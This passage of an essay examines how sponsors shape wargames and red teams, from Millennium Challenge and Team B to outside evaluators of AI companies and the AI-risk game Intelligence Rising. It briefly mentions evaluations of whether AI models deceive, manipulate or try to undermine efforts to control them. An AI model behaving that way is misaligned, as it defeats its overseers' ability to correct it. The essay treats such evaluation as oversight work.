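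Favourable results were also reported without their context. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports an air force general's claim that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. The general may have been describing strikes that took place before the white cell started switching Red's radars on and off, but a reader of the magazine could not have known that the timing was in question.

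### The games before Midway

Japan lost several carriers in June 1942 while trying to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Its naval staff had played through the plan about a month earlier. In the popular account, told by the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in the game, which offended the officers who had planned the operation, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid upsetting their superiors.

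The fuller story comes from a book that two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published after the war. In their account, Okumiya was the umpire and rolled dice for an attack by American bombers based on Midway. He got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, so that only *Kaga* sank. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next stage of the games, which dealt with operations in the South Pacific.

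There are two reasons to doubt that the ruling mattered much. In the real battle, the bombers based on Midway didn't hit a single carrier, and aircraft from American carriers sank the Japanese ones. Ugaki may well have wanted his plan to look safe, but his three hits were still closer than Okumiya's nine to what the Midway bombers achieved. Bringing *Kaga* back for a separate operation also made some sense, for the same reason that Kernan refloated his fleet.

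The witnesses are also imperfect. Okumiya was an umpire describing, years later and after the defeat had become famous, how a superior had overruled him. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida's account of the battle itself is wrong on important points. The story of the dice may still be true, but the most quoted example of a rigged wargame rests largely on Okumiya's word.

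### What game directors have seen

Most interference is less dramatic than refloating a fleet. Downes-Martin, who has more than thirty years' experience of wargaming, writes that a game's director can face interference from superiors, senior players and the sponsor, and he reports an episode of each.

In one case, a senior officer above the director and the sponsor's representative demanded changes in the middle of a major game. The director objected on analytical grounds but was overruled. Information from before the changes could no longer be compared with information from after them, and the sponsor lost some of the information he had paid for. The two officials apparently didn't understand what effect the changes would have.

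In the second case, a retired three-star officer redesigned the game during play while leading a team. The redesign seriously damaged the results, which were meant for a serving four-star commander. Downes-Martin blames the director for lacking the skill and courage to challenge the officer.

The third episode ended better. A sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor most wanted from a game and saw no need for the two to meet. He refused to go on without a meeting, and there the sponsor flatly contradicted his staff. A director who had trusted the staff would have biased the game toward a wish the sponsor didn't have. So a conclusion meant to please a sponsor may only reflect a junior official's guess at what the sponsor wants.

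None of these people needed to be dishonest. Downes-Martin thinks senior officers who have spent years managing lose their technical skill without noticing, and past success makes them overconfident about events they can't control. Many also change jobs every year or two, so a sponsor may press for quick results because he is about to leave.

Downes-Martin raises the possibility of dishonesty, using three risk factors from David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud. In nearly every case Goodstein looked at, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to come out exactly the same twice. Downes-Martin observes that all three could apply to the senior people around any important wargame.

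That is a fair warning but weak evidence, because the same factors are present in much honest work. If 20 of 1,000 games were doctored, and all three factors were present in those 20 and in 700 of the honest games, a game with all three would have about a 3% chance of being doctored, compared with 2% for games in general. Without knowing how often the factors occur in honest games, nobody can say how much suspicion they justify.

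Weuve and colleagues, at the Center for Naval Analyses and the US Naval War College, tried to list everything that can go wrong in a wargame. An early version has 21 failures in five groups: purpose, politics, design, assessment and analysis. Only some of them involve what people want. The politics group includes outcomes fixed in advance and players who won't go against the habits of their own service, and the analysis group includes rejecting inconvenient conclusions. Many of the others are ordinary incompetence, such as untrained analysts or too few controllers. Elsewhere they warn that players behave differently when someone from their own command is watching, or when they know that outsiders will read the report.

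The list is a useful corrective because a sponsor's critics tend to see a motive behind every odd ruling. Rubel's essay in the same volume describes how a deadline alone can distort a game. Professional games have to finish on a set day, so when play runs late, the director skips ahead and assumes that the players made certain decisions in between. From then on, the umpires are partly making up the story. Rubel knew of hardly any game reports that disclosed this, but Joint Forces Command's final report did.

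A working group of the Military Operations Research Society made a different distinction, between benign and malign games. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, call a game malign if it looks valid and deceives a decision-maker into a bad decision. They consider this worse than a game that is merely invalid and useless, which a sponsor can ignore. The group thinks that, at best, the deceivers believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them.

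Millennium Challenge shows that the distinction between benign and malign is hard to apply. The altered rulings looked malign to Van Riper, but the same generals who allowed them held two concepts back. A game could also be benign when used for training but malign when used as evidence.

The group's definition of a valid game requires an honest report, play that follows the design and, oddly, the sponsor's acceptance of the game as valid. A game that met the first two conditions would therefore be invalid if its sponsor rejected it. The group probably meant only that a rejected game does no good, but that is a matter of usefulness, which it defines separately.

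### Who wins in whose game

Haffa and Patton (2001) had played on both sides, and served as neutral assessors, in the large annual games of the US army, navy and air force. They report in *Wargames* that Blue, the US side, usually won, but that the details varied with the host. Aircraft carriers sank routinely in army and air force games but rarely in Global, the navy's own game, where umpires let the enemy shoot down the air force's stealth bombers.

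If that is right, the results favoured whichever service was paying, and the US government, which funds all three, got contradictory advice. This is also the closest these records come to a comparison between sponsors, which would separate influence from ordinary error. But it is an impression from memory, and the hosts differed in more than the results they wanted. Army planners, for example, may know less about protecting a carrier.

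Haffa and Patton also explain how a game can make a concept look better than it is without anyone overruling an umpire. An air force game was meant to stress-test the idea of sending a small fighter force to primitive bases to stop an invasion. The idea depended on advanced anti-tank weapons. Earlier that year, RAND research had suggested that these weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised success rate against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The assessors still used pre-game estimates that assumed the advertised rate, and they didn't check whether enough of the weapons would reach the bases. The game's conclusion was that the concept was workable.

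In a navy game, Blue's commander kept his ships out of shallow water for fear of mines and submarines, and won from the other side of a peninsula. The shallow water contained no mines or submarines. His caution made sense for him, but it kept the navy from learning whether its ships could survive in shallow water, which was one of the questions it most needed to answer. The navy's doctrine went untested even though nobody had intervened to protect it.

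When the computer models in another game fell behind the pace of play, the lead assessor adjudicated by what Haffa and Patton call the "make stuff up" method. He used earlier computer runs to produce a reasonable, if somewhat favourable, estimate of Blue's losses to a missile attack, and explained his reasoning to the players the next morning.

Haffa and Patton have preferences too. They argue for stealthy bombers and submarines, and they list the value of stealth among the lessons common to all three services' games. They may be right, but advocates of stealth are also more likely to remember the games in which it worked.

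### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of this evidence comes from people's memories of games that went wrong. Weuve and colleagues report that they began by recalling past failures and extrapolating from them, then looked for a theory because that method seemed too limited. The theory helped them organise the list of failures, but they couldn't use it to work out how often each one occurs.

There are also fewer independent sources than documents. Rubel wrote an essay listing five kinds of failure, and Downes-Martin expanded the list fourfold. Downes-Martin then wrote the article on the three interfering parties and chaired the working group on malign games, which included Peter Perla, another contributor to the list. Where these documents agree, it is partly because the same people were continuing one discussion over fourteen years.

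Game directors benefit from the conclusion that sponsors and senior players should leave them alone, and Downes-Martin's advice would give directors more authority. Others involved in his episodes might describe them differently. The retired three-star may have believed he was rescuing a badly designed game, but nobody has published his version. Downes-Martin does, however, criticise weak and incompetent directors as harshly as interfering generals.

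Admissions by people who benefited from a scripted exercise deserve more weight than accusations by its critics. Joint Forces Command had good reason to deny that it had scripted the exercise, and its senior officers publicly denied it. Its own report is therefore much stronger evidence than Van Riper's angry criticism. The report confirms his central charge but not all of his complaints.

The written record could understate the misuse of defence wargames as easily as overstate it. Nobody has counted the games that ran cleanly, and a director who quietly gave in to pressure would not want to publish the story. Rubel, whose position at the Naval War College gave him a good view, wrote that misuse was routine in the Defense Department, but this was his opinion rather than a measured rate.

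### Unwelcome results that people accepted

Some sponsors have accepted bad news from a game. One of the army's games about warfare in 2020 showed that no practical fuel supply could keep the planned fighting vehicles moving for as long as the concept required. According to Haffa and Patton, this prompted research into storing hydrogen for fuel cells. In another, Blue's submarines were unexpectedly good at hitting mobile missile launchers, but each carried only 12 of the right weapons. The Pentagon's research agency then started a project to increase the load of the navy's new submarines at least tenfold.

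Both findings were unwelcome, but they suited the people who received them because each called for new equipment. Findings that threatened existing plans were less readily accepted. Air force players struggled in games where an enemy kept them out of nearby bases, yet few of them argued for buying more long-range aircraft and fewer short-range fighters. Haffa and Patton sum up the general reaction as "If we don't have access, we won't go." Senior army leaders opposed their own service's futuristic games, and later versions looked 10 to 15 years ahead instead of 20.

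A sponsor can also acknowledge a finding on paper without acting on it. In 1996 the Pentagon began a series of tabletop games called Dynamic Commitment, which worked through about 50 possible operations to support a review of defence strategy. Specialised aircraft for surveillance and electronic warfare repeatedly ran short in the games. In the review, the Pentagon acknowledged that commanders were likely to use these aircraft very heavily but maintained that it was allocating them well. In 1999 the air war over Kosovo stretched the same aircraft to their limits.

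These few cases suggest that sponsors accept an unwelcome result more readily when acting on it means getting something new than when it means giving something up. Haffa and Patton chose the examples to make an argument about reform, so their selection could partly explain the pattern.

The clearest acceptance of defeat came from Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue in Millennium Challenge and whose fleet was sunk. He told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he should have done. Bell was promoted to four-star general soon afterwards, which he attributed to learning from the defeat, and he estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. He drew that lesson from the first few days of the exercise, before the white cell began writing Red's moves.

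## Red teams and their independence

Bell could set up 20 red teams because he was a general and had come to want them. Red teams have no authority of their own. The organisation that sets a red team's scope and receives its report usually also appoints and pays its members, who may hope to work there afterwards. Any of these ties can lead to red-team capture, in which the team loses its independence to that organisation, even if nobody orders it to go easy.

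### How capture happens

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study for the US defense secretary by a Defense Science Board task force of outside experts, lists several reasons red teams fail. Some let the bureaucracy capture them, and others capture themselves by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". A red team inside a headquarters usually knows exactly what would please its sponsor, unlike the survey respondents who ignored researchers' hints.

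Too much distance can also ruin a red team. Decision-makers ignore a team that has no route to them, and a team that hardly talks to the programme it is criticising becomes "just another sideline critic". The task force described the job as managing a trade-off between independence and interaction. One American missile-defence project illustrates the problem. Small groups of young officers and engineers, working without classified information, built devices to defeat the defences, and several of these devices reached flight tests. After the project had run more than a dozen rounds, the task force couldn't tell whether the groups had much effect on the programme.

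The navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its own missile submarines did better, and was still running after about thirty years. The task force credited its steady funding, its access to the submarines' details and its freedom to criticise. The programme also answered to a senior official who could order changes and who did not run the submarine force. In *Red Team* (2015), Zenko similarly advises that a team be far enough outside the organisation to be objective, but far enough inside to know how it works. He describes the US aviation regulator's red team, which repeatedly got past airport security before September 2001 but couldn't get the agency to act on its warnings.

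Owners who want a mild red-team report can usually get one without editing it. They can appoint people who already share the organisation's assumptions, or fund the team one year at a time so that its members worry about renewal. They can also leave the weakest part of the system out of scope, and everything in the report will still be true. If they have the right to edit, they can soften the summary, which is all that most readers see, or delay the report until after the decision it was meant to inform.

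Career ties may be the hardest obstacle to a red team's independence to remove. Most members go back to ordinary jobs, and the task force described how awkward it is for an engineer to have to challenge a chief engineer he has worked for and will work for again. People who test AI models for a living have a similar problem, since the companies that make the models are obvious next employers.

The task force relied mostly on its members' experience and on briefings, so it couldn't say how often capture happens. It also had ties to Donald Rumsfeld, who led the Pentagon when the task force reported to it, and it singled out the influence of a 1998 commission on missile threats that he had chaired. The commission looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached a different conclusion. That conclusion may have been a good one, but the task force praised the commission's effect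 on the missile-defence programme without examining its accuracy.

The task force counted such rival interpretations as a kind of red teaming and called them "team B", after a 1976 exercise. Task force member John Foster had sat on the board that commissioned that exercise, and another member, Jasper Welch, had advised its outside team.

### Choosing a gloomy team

American intelligence agencies send the president agreed judgements called National Intelligence Estimates. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that these estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It had some grounds for this belief. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the 1964 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 by then.

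The board asked President Ford to let outsiders analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Members of the board then helped choose three outside teams. Two studied Soviet missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the Soviet leaders' aims and is the one people usually mean by Team B.

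Team B's members explained in the preface to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had "deliberately selected" experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their mandate was to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied, but not whether there was a good case that they were less threatening. Pipes, the team's leader, was also chosen for his views, and he had a say in choosing others. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, who then joined the advisory panel.

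After twelve weeks, Team B reported that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority in every branch of the military, including nuclear forces, and seemed to have concluded that they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. Versions of its findings soon reached the newspapers.

Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee supported the idea of outside criticism but concluded that the make-up of Pipes's team had predetermined the outcome. It thought the two technical teams had contributed constructively, with real give and take. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

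Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. He argued that a sensible Team B in 1962, after the scare over a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist, would have consisted of people who doubted the gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee couldn't judge the quality of two estimates while refusing to ask which was right.

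Moynihan's argument works if everyone treats the team's report as a lawyer's brief. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that the agencies have underrated a threat. A team picked for its pessimism might report an underrated threat 95% of the time when there is one and 80% of the time when there isn't. Its alarming report should then raise the reader's estimate only to 54%. The same report from a mixed team that is right four times in five would raise it to 80%. The pessimistic team's arguments may still be excellent, and a reader can weigh them one at a time, but its alarming verdict alone is very weak evidence. A reassuring verdict from that team would be much stronger evidence, because it would lower the estimate to 20%.

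### How Team B's findings held up

Raymond Garthoff, who wrote the CIA's account, later found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the intelligence estimates were wrong, and that its corrections on several specific points all exaggerated the danger. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also predicted a mobile missile-defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. When the agencies found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, the team treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It described a relentless military build-up when Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending, and they did not raise it for another nine years.

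Garthoff had a stake in the dispute, because he had worked on CIA estimates and helped to negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union, and Team B's supporters disliked both. But the bomber count doesn't depend on his opinions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a 1989 internal CIA review that found the agency had also "substantially overestimated" the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. The advisory board seems to have been correcting for the underestimates of the 1960s at about the time the agencies began to overestimate the threat.

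Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Mirror-imaging is a real fault, and the Defense Science Board lists it among the ways red teams themselves fail. Garthoff concedes that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war, but he finds no evidence that they ever thought they could.

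An outside team can therefore be independent of the organisation it reviews and still depend on someone else. Pipes's team was independent of the CIA, but a board that already thought the CIA complacent had created it. The episode is good evidence that a sponsor can choose a team that will give an alarming answer, since the team said openly how the choice was made. But nobody ran a comparison to measure the size of the effect. A second team of doubters with the same data and the same twelve weeks might have been just as wrong in the other direction. The contrast with the technical teams fits the theory that preferences matter most on questions nobody can check soon, though the judgement that those teams did well came from the same Senate committee, which had declined to ask who was right.

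### Working inside an AI company

AI companies run their own crisis exercises and also let outsiders test their models. These evaluators depend on the company more than Team B depended on the CIA, because no president can order the company to hand over its data. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes notes on the terms it works under so that readers can compare them.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026), written for METR in October, assessed Anthropic's account of the danger that its models would act against people's wishes. In November METR published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR 2026). METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which led to METR's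 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Evaluation | What the evaluators had | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Remote access to the model, including its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Withhold approval; its communications and legal staff had to agree to publication |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's report | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
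| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Remote access to the model and some company information | Review and edit it, with METR signing off the final text |
| METR on Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact anything non-public, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

When a company can veto publication, the reports it blocks can distort the public record. If evaluators write ten reviews, three of them critical, and companies block two of those three, readers see eight honest reviews, one of them critical. They conclude that about 12% of reviews find problems, when the real figure is 30%. Anthropic didn't use its veto on Jurkovic and colleagues, who made minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, but an evaluator who expects a veto may write a gentler draft that the company has no reason to block.

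Reviewers can address some of these problems with little effort by publishing their drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it expected the company to revise the report in response, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

Refusing a company's money does less for an evaluator's independence than it might seem, because the company still controls access, the evaluator's most valuable asset. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

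Anthropic set out new terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The statement gave six METR staff access like that of employees and compared them to bank examiners, the government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner.

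### A less comfortable answer than the company's

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. By then its Claude models wrote most of the code the company added to its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe AI had doubled the speed.

METR's staff also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" describes that figure correctly, but METR suggested that "roughly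 two" would have told readers more.

The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, as the company claimed, but it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it wasn't relying on observations of current ones.

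METR's own estimate, in the longer assessment, was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

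The two organisations disagreed less than the headlines implied. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. That is rough arithmetic on an uncertain guess, but it suggests that the public sentence in August was defensible and that its fault was to leave out the company's own doubts.

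METR's leanings also matter, because people who join an organisation that looks for dangerous abilities in AI may be readier than most to find them. METR's agreement that the risk was low therefore deserves more weight than its suspicion about the threshold, since the agreement goes against that leaning. But Anthropic had privately admitted that a factor above two was plausible, which supports the suspicion. Anthropic's wishes weren't simple either. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in September named AI building its own successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

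Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. The company said the confidential details could help rival developers speed up their own work. That is a good reason, since a cautious company shouldn't publish details that would speed up AI research. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

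The gaps matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous and nobody else can try a different interpretation. METR reported that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain what it showed as a whole. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so the company had some influence over what the evaluators saw as well as what they could publish.

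### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, Transluce investigates how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The agreements also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and cool-off periods, which are commonly used to keep people from moving straight from judging a company to working for it.

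These assessments are narrow and fairly short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent such behaviour. That experience should help its staff find their way around, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a company it has collaborated with, which is the trade-off the Defense Science Board described.

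Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This helps protect against a narrow scope, because readers who know that a team never examined some system won't mistake its silence about that system for approval. A request to delay publication is harder to judge. Waiting a few weeks for a security hole to be fixed is sensible, but the same delay could hold back a critical finding until after the model's release.

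Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He finds it plausible that the agreements meet OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord, as the company says, but worries that by citing the accord and leaving out Altman's promise, OpenAI was retreating from the stronger commitment.

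Access is only part of the problem, as the aviation regulator's red team discovered. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, so nobody outside the company has yet seen how OpenAI responds to bad news from an embedded assessor.

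## What has been recorded in AI risk games

The designers of Intelligence Rising invented the game, ran it and wrote up the results themselves. No company could veto what they published and no sponsor edited it, but the record depends on three people who already cared a lot about the subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and describe their paper as the first to report results from gaming the future of AI.

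### How a session of Intelligence Rising works

The game began in 2017 as a free-form role-play, and the designers gave it rules at two workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the United States, China and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its AI researchers among projects. The teams commit to their choices before seeing the others' and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens using each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and sometimes a die.

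In the online version, which most of the 43 games used in some form, AI research advances along two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. There are four levels, and at the fourth a team can build "radically transformative AI", whose effects the designers compare to those of farming or the steam engine. It can be a single agent pursuing goals or a broad collection of AI services. New AI products create "concerns", harms written into the game in advance, which teams can use actions to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and all four teams can lose together.

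Players can try anything, so facilitators have to make many decisions on the spot. They decide what happens if Washington tries to nationalise Alphabet, for example, and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, which can determine the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators handled these questions somewhat differently, so the same move could have ended differently under another facilitator. They also acknowledge that the facilitators' impressions weren't independent, because the three regularly compared notes. Comparing notes probably made their rulings more alike too.

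### What the players did

In almost every game, somebody championed AI safety. Players often chose to pause AI development, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "perhaps less realistic", and they resisted futures in which one company captures everything.

Recruitment could explain much of this. People heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI risk. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this expertise as a source of realism, and it probably made the moves better informed. But a group of players who hope to work on AI safety will produce a champion of AI safety whether or not a real cabinet or boardroom would.

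Players may resist a one-company future simply because they want to stay in the game. If Alphabet wins everything in the third turn, the other three teams have nothing left to do, though they have set aside an afternoon to play.

Players seemed to want pauses, but no team ever delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies talked a great deal about safety but cut corners near the end, when they feared a rival would reach transformative AI first. This is compatible with the popularity of pauses if the pauses came earlier and a single team in a race made the final decision.

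If one team in ten would have delayed, 43 games without a delay would happen only about 1% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of who played. It also does not look like wishful thinking, because many of the players came from backgrounds where people worry about this outcome. A facilitator would also remember a result like this correctly without notes.

The games may exaggerate how reckless real companies would be. They lasted four to five hours on average, and by the end players probably wanted to see what the AI would do, which they could find out at no risk. Real executives risk their own lives and everyone else's. However, they also answer to investors, while the players lost no money by waiting.

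The results about China are much weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and steadier, because American elections kept disrupting agreements. Games in which a Republican president replaced a Democratic one tended to end badly for the world. After years of watching these games, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning an AI race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

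The players were predominantly American and European, and more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Of the games for which the paper lists a country, 21 took place in the United Kingdom and none in China. The facilitators caution that players who felt confident in a role may not have portrayed it accurately, and they found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents. So the responsible Chinese government and erratic Republican presidents in these games may reflect what a mostly British and American group of AI specialists imagines. The facilitators reasonably treat the wide variation in how players portrayed Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty, but their change of mind about China rests on the same kind of evidence.

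### Results that came from the rules

Some of the game's lessons were built into its rules. One of the insights that Gruetzemacher and colleagues most want to pass on to policymakers is that governments will constantly be catching up with the last generation of AI. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games, but they also explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early.

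The limit of two policy actions per turn makes it even harder for a government to catch up. If the two companies together create four new concerns in a turn and each takes one action to address, a government that does nothing else can address only two. Global stability, which starts at 7 on a ten-point scale, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because so many concerns went unaddressed.

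The result is only partly circular, because governments in the game were free to act early and mostly didn't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the governments' policies reactive and not very inventive. But how much that reveals about real governments depends on how hard the rules made it to do better.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on recent research into how to regulate advanced AI, and left the games that used it out of their analysis. They could use those games to test their earlier finding that governments fell behind the companies. If governments with the policy tree kept up, the earlier result would be due in large part to the lack of good options in the game. If they still fell behind, the finding would be considerably stronger.

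When designers choose who gets a place in a game, they also decide whose influence matters in its story. A player of Intelligence Rising wrote *AGI development role playing game*, a home-made version published on an effective altruism forum, and gave the "AI Alignment Community" a place alongside governments and companies. In December 2024 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) ran a game called Age of Intelligence for thirty students and staff. It had five teams of powerful countries and technology companies, plus an environmental activist and an investigative journalist.

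Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend their short list of players by arguing that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, so a game with four teams can still produce plausible stories. They add that including more actors would probably be wise. An activist might not affect who builds the most powerful AI, but could lead players to discuss the public's reaction to it.

The organisers also influence players before the first turn. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides, promises players "dynamics and decision junctures representative of the future of AI tech development". A player who reads this has some reason to treat whatever happens in the game as a forecast. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, describes the aim as letting decision-makers test their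 own assumptions. The paper gives a second aim, raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The aims can conflict, because players who test their assumptions might conclude that they were worrying too much.

### The pace of progress in the game

The clearest example of influence in Intelligence Rising is the sped-up pace of AI progress. The designers did not mean to present this pace as accurate at the time, but it came closer to reality than their own estimates.

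A player who left the game expecting faster progress had reached the conclusion the designers wanted. That conclusion was alarming, and it was also more accurate than the one the designers would have given by following their best guess, so a result can be wrong even when nobody has influenced it.

A push improves an estimate if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. If the designers' honest estimate put some ability ten years away and it arrived in six, the estimate was wrong by four years. Moving it five years closer reduces the error to one year, but moving it nine years closer increases the error to five. The designers couldn't have known in 2019 how large their error was, so the improvement was partly luck.

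Luck may not be the whole explanation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite evidence that both experts and professional forecasters had underestimated AI's progress. When a whole field's estimates are too low, people who deliberately guess high may do better than people who try to be neutral. But once forecasters have raised their estimates to allow for past mistakes, guessing high by the same amount would overshoot.

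The designers themselves judged the pace accurate. They concede that they didn't foresee the release of ChatGPT, although they had modelled a sudden boom in AI products. Even if the game gets the speed of research right, other parts of it, such as how governments behave, could be wrong.

It is unknown whether the push changed players' minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players generally arrived fairly confident about the future of AI and came to appreciate how uncertain it is, but this is the facilitators' impression. In their 2024 paper, they promised a separate evaluation of the players by Mani and colleagues. They still promised it in the version published in the journal *Futures* in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. The lead author is presumably Lara Mani, whom the paper names as having helped create the online version of the game, so this evaluation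 would also come from inside the project.

### Who kept the records

Facilitators filled in a form for 17 of the games, describing who played, what happened and how strongly each of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, featured. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. For the rest, the paper relies on memory, in some cases of sessions held several years earlier.

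Missing records matter more if facilitators were more likely to fill in a form for memorable games. Suppose 13 of the 43 games ended in dramatic collapse, and facilitators filled in forms for 8 of those and 9 of the other 30. Collapse would then appear in 47% of the recorded games, compared with 30% of all games.

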